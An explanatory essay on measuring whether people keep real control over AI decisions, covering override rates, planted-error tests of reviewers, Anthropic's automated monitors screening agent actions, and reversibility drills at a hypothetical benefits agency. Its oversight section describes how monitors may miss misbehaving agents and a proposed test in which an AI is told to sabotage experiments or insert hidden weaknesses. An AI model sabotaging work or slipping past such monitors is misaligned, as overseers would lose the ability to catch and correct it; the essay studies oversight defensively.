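According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Engineers direct and review this work, but one employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The 80 per cent figure doesn't measure how common such days are. The disempowerment post suggests interviewing the people who use AI, and an organisation can also record things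 that reflect power more directly than the amount of use does.

### Six indicators and how they mislead

Software can log the override rate automatically, but a falling rate, like a low one, may mean either that the system makes fewer mistakes or that people catch fewer of them. Anthropic's staff corrected Claude or took over from it steadily less often over the year to June 2026, and Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent. But a Claude model judged these sessions, and it counted one as successful only if the agent clearly did the task without needing correction. If an engineer overlooked a mistake, the model had one less sign that the session had failed. Progress on outside benchmarks suggests that much of the rise is real, but doesn't show exactly how much.

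Time per decision is also easy to log, but the average can mislead. An officer who spends 72 seconds on every file can check almost nothing. Another who spends 30 seconds on 95 per cent of her files and 14.5 minutes on the rest also averages 72 seconds, and may be reviewing very well. So an organisation should record how the time varies, and whether reviewers slow down on the cases that turn out to be wrong. At Anthropic, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2024. Someone who used to review for an hour a day would need eight hours to give each line the same attention. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck, which is mildly reassuring because it means code still has to wait for reviewers. It would be more worrying if the queue disappeared without any new reviewers or better tools.

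An organisation can track the scope of a system's authority by listing the kinds of decision the system makes or recommends and seeing how the list grows. In a simple count, a change of address has the same weight as an eviction, so the list needs some weighting by what is at stake.

Measuring the share of options that AI generates requires recording where each option in a decision paper came from. This share overstates AI's influence if AI supplies nine options out of ten and the committee always picks the tenth. It understates AI's influence if a manager gets an option from a chatbot and enters it as her own. A better method is for people to write down their options before they see the AI's list. RAND's Boudreaux does this because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever a model gives him. Comparing the two lists shows what the AI added and, more importantly, what it left out.

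The disempowerment post suggests that people have less power when they are less able to predict what a system will do. An artist who can realise a particular vision has more control than one who types prompts and picks from the results. An organisation could test this by showing staff new cases and asking them to predict what the AI will recommend. The test should contain equal numbers of approvals and refusals, because if the AI approves 90 per cent of claims, someone who always guesses "approve" will otherwise be right about 90 per cent of the time. Even a perfect score would show only that people understand the system, since a claimant may know exactly why the software will refuse her and be unable to do anything about it.

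The last indicator is how much control people say they have. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, a staff questionnaire, asks people what percentage of their work involved AI a year earlier, in bands of 20 points. The answers measure use rather than control. The survey also starts by asking for the respondent's name, which might discourage people from admitting that they no longer understand their own project. An anonymous question about when they last rejected an AI recommendation, and what happened next, would be more useful.

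Staff surveys can be inaccurate even when they ask the right questions. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that AI had multiplied their output by about four, but the company thinks the true figure was lower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and concluded that a staff survey in it gave little evidence about overall risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the coarseness and framing of the questions, and earlier research showing that people answer such questions inaccurately. Staff may find a loss of control even harder to report, since Boudreaux expects it to feel like convenience or relief. Managers should therefore take reports of lost control seriously, without being much reassured by staff who say they aren't losing it.

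### Planting known errors

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers override 20. They might be choosing carefully or at random.

| | Careful reviewers | Random overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 18 of 50 (36%) | About 1 of 50 (2%) |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 2 of 950 (0.2%) | About 19 of 950 (2%) |

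An organisation can fill in the last two rows only if it knows which recommendations were wrong, and it usually doesn't. But it can create some cases in which it does know. The disempowerment post proposes sending reviewers examples that they ought to flag and seeing whether they flag them. If a manager slips 100 known errors in among the real recommendations, the careful reviewers should catch about 36 and the random ones about 2. When reviewers catch a share p of n planted errors, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly

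± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For 36 catches out of 100, this is about 9 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 27 and 45 per cent. The formula is inaccurate near zero, but an exact calculation for 2 catches gives a range from 0.2 to 7 per cent. The ranges are far apart, so one test is enough to distinguish the two groups of reviewers. Smaller changes are harder to detect. If the careful reviewers caught 36 errors one year and 26 the next, the difference could easily be chance.

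The test also measures power in the sense of making a difference to the outcome, because it changes the machine's output while keeping the facts of the case the same. Even the careful reviewers let 64 of the 100 wrong recommendations through, so the AI's recommendation determined the outcome in most of these cases.

Organisations can also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors their reviewers miss. If the reviewers catch 36 per cent of the planted errors and 18 real ones, there were probably about 18/0.36 = 50 real errors, of which 32 took effect. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are easier to spot, the estimate will be too low.

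Planting too many errors might make reviewers suspicious. If 5 per cent of 1,000 recommendations are already wrong, adding 100 errors would raise the share to nearly 14 per cent. Adding the same 100 to 10,000 recommendations would raise it only to about 6 per cent. Somebody outside the team also has to cancel every planted error that reviewers miss, before a claimant loses money or a patient gets the wrong drug.

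A commenter on the post objects that such tests concentrate on expected failures that are easy to set up, and ignore institutional causes, such as staff who fear liability if they act or managers who respond slowly to a problem that staff have correctly identified. The tests do partly capture the effect of fear, because a reviewer who notices an error and stays silent counts as having missed it, which lowers the catch rate. They don't show why the rate is low, but private interviews afterwards could help explain it. The tests don't measure slow responses, because they stop once a reviewer has flagged the error, so an organisation should also record how long it takes to correct a fault after somebody reports it.

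### What AI companies measure

Mistakes in supervising AI matter especially at companies that use it to build more AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose fourteen metrics for research and development (R&D) at these companies. They want to track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. More reliable AI could narrow the gap, but faster research could widen it, because people would have more to check and each decision might matter more.

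One of the fourteen metrics is a survey about high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run or releasing a model. Whoever signs off would record whether AI drew up the first options, supplied analysis, made recommendations that people adopted with little change, or raised a risk that changed the decision. They would also record what human oversight the AI had. This metric comes closest to detecting agenda control, but it depends on researchers' own judgement, and Chan and colleagues note that researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

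To measure defects that escape review, a company would take random samples of AI-written code and analyses. It would record who reviewed each one and how, whether it had defects, how serious they were and when somebody found them. This method captures mistakes that AI really makes, which planted errors may not resemble. But it misses defects that nobody finds, and experts may disagree about whether a scientific analysis is faulty.

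Software could also track researchers' time by using AI to classify what is on their screens. This would show a shift from designing experiments to reviewing AI's work, but not how hard people are thinking, and staff may object to being watched. A simpler metric is a list of what AI may do with and without human approval. Chan and colleagues warn that such lists can differ from practice, since approval may be a formality. They recommend combining metrics. If AI plays a growing part in high-stakes decisions while more defects turn up in its work, for instance, that is more concerning than either trend alone.

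In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced measures of AI's share of the research, the oversight of agents, and the use of computing power. Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that "led" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The figure largely measures adoption, because it doesn't show how well the person supervises or who chose the task. Anthropic also acknowledges that companies have no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

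The figures on oversight are more informative. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and an automated monitor screened every action before it took effect. It blocked over 21,000 of the more than a billion decisions that month, or one in 47,000. A second system examines agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People see about 50 of those each week, or one in 2,000.

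A low share of blocked decisions is ambiguous in the same way as a low override rate, since either well-behaved agents or a poor monitor could produce it. Chan and colleagues propose a test that would distinguish between the two. The company would tell an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert hidden weaknesses in a sealed copy of its working environment, then count how many attempts its overseers caught. This would be a planted-error test of the whole oversight system, including the automated monitors.

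Other published figures cover parts of the list. Anthropic used about 6 per cent of its AI R&D computing power for safety work in a sample week in July. According to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, OpenAI has said it will regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour, and has published the first six. Anthropic has also reported that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. That figure covers only bugs that had already caused incidents, so it doesn't measure escaped defects as a share of all faulty code. The companies' figures also include little about who shaped their high-stakes decisions, information that Chan and colleagues rate as highly sensitive.

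Outsiders can't easily check what companies do publish. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, but they may not be able to publish everything they see. When Anthropic removed evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had the right to disclose the removal and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepting that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report sensitive figures confidentially to governments, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. This would let a body independent of the companies act on the figures, though the public would have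 to take the results on trust.

### Working without AI for two weeks

None of these figures measures whether people could take decisions back. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require expertise, knowledge of how the institution works, and ways for people to deliberate together. One way to test this is a reversibility drill, in which a team does its normal work without AI for a set period. The drill resembles the temporary disconnection that Winner proposed, but adds measurements.

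Suppose a benefits agency has 20 clerks and an AI system that recommends decisions on 1,000 claims a day. For two weeks, a team of four clerks, who handle 200 of those claims a day, works without seeing the recommendations. The system still makes them, and a supervisor compares them with the clerks' decisions to stop serious mistakes before they reach a claimant. Afterwards, experts check a sample of the claims on which the clerks and the system disagreed, and a sample of those on which they agreed.

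If the four clerks correctly decide 120 claims a day, they can handle 60 per cent of their normal caseload. At that rate, all 20 clerks could decide 600 claims a day, and the agency would need 34 to decide 1,000. If recruiting and training the other 14 took six months, or about 125 working days, a backlog of 400 × 125 = 50,000 claims would build up. This gives the agency's managers a realistic idea of what going back would involve. They might accept that after a serious failure, but not over a small disagreement with the supplier.

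The agency should also track the clerks' progress during the drill. If they manage 80 claims on the first day and 120 a day by the second week, their skills were rusty rather than lost. The agency should also note who decided the difficult claims. If two clerks close to retirement decided most of them, the result of a drill in three years could be much worse.

A drill can make an organisation look readier than it is, because volunteers may be its most confident staff and a team with a month's notice can practise. Choosing the team at random and giving it only a few days' warning would help. Two weeks is also too short to show whether managers could set policy without the AI's analysis, so managers should take part too, for example by planning next year's budget without it. The drill costs money because other staff have to handle the claims that the team can't reach.

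### Four years at a benefits agency

Six of these measurements, taken once a year, would be enough for an agency to tell a transfer of power from delegation or no change. The figures here are invented.

| Indicator | Year 1 | Year 4, transfer | Year 4, healthy delegation | Year 4, no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who use AI daily | 30% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Claims on which AI recommends a decision | 20% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
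| Override rate | 3% | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Planted errors caught | 40% | 5% | 45% | 40% |
| Normal caseload that staff can handle in a drill | 85% | 15% | 60% | 85% |
| Time to correct a fault that staff have reported | 2 weeks | Not corrected after a year of trying | 1 week | 2 weeks |

The first row is the same in every outcome. In the last column, nearly everyone has started using AI, but for drafting letters and looking up rules, so clerks decide claims much as they did before. The second and third rows show whether AI has taken on more of the decisions, but you need the last three to tell transfer from healthy delegation.

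Under healthy delegation, the AI recommends a decision on most claims, and staff accept nearly all of them. But staff catch almost half of the planted errors, could do much of the work themselves, and get faults corrected within a week. Under transfer, 95 of every 100 wrong recommendations would take effect, staff could decide only a small part of the claims without the system, and nobody has managed to change how it decides.

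The last row also helps show whether power went to a machine or to other people, such as a supplier who wants a new contract before fixing the fault. The agency should therefore record how long each correction took and who could have made it.

Chan and colleagues caution that many of their metrics register automation only after it has happened, when there may be less chance to respond. The agency could partly address this by setting limits in advance. For example, it might decide not to give the AI any new kinds of claim if staff catch fewer than 25 of 100 planted errors. Staff who normally catch 40 per cent of them would almost never score that low by chance, so managers would find it hard to dismiss the result as bad luck.

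Real results will probably be mixed. If staff catch few planted errors but do well in the drill, they still have the skill but are not using it, perhaps because they have only 72 seconds for each claim. The agency can reduce the caseload and test them again. If staff catch many errors but could handle only 15 per cent of the work without the system, they still have a say in individual decisions, but the agency depends on the system and would struggle to replace it. The agency then needs to train more clerks before those who remember the old way of working retire.
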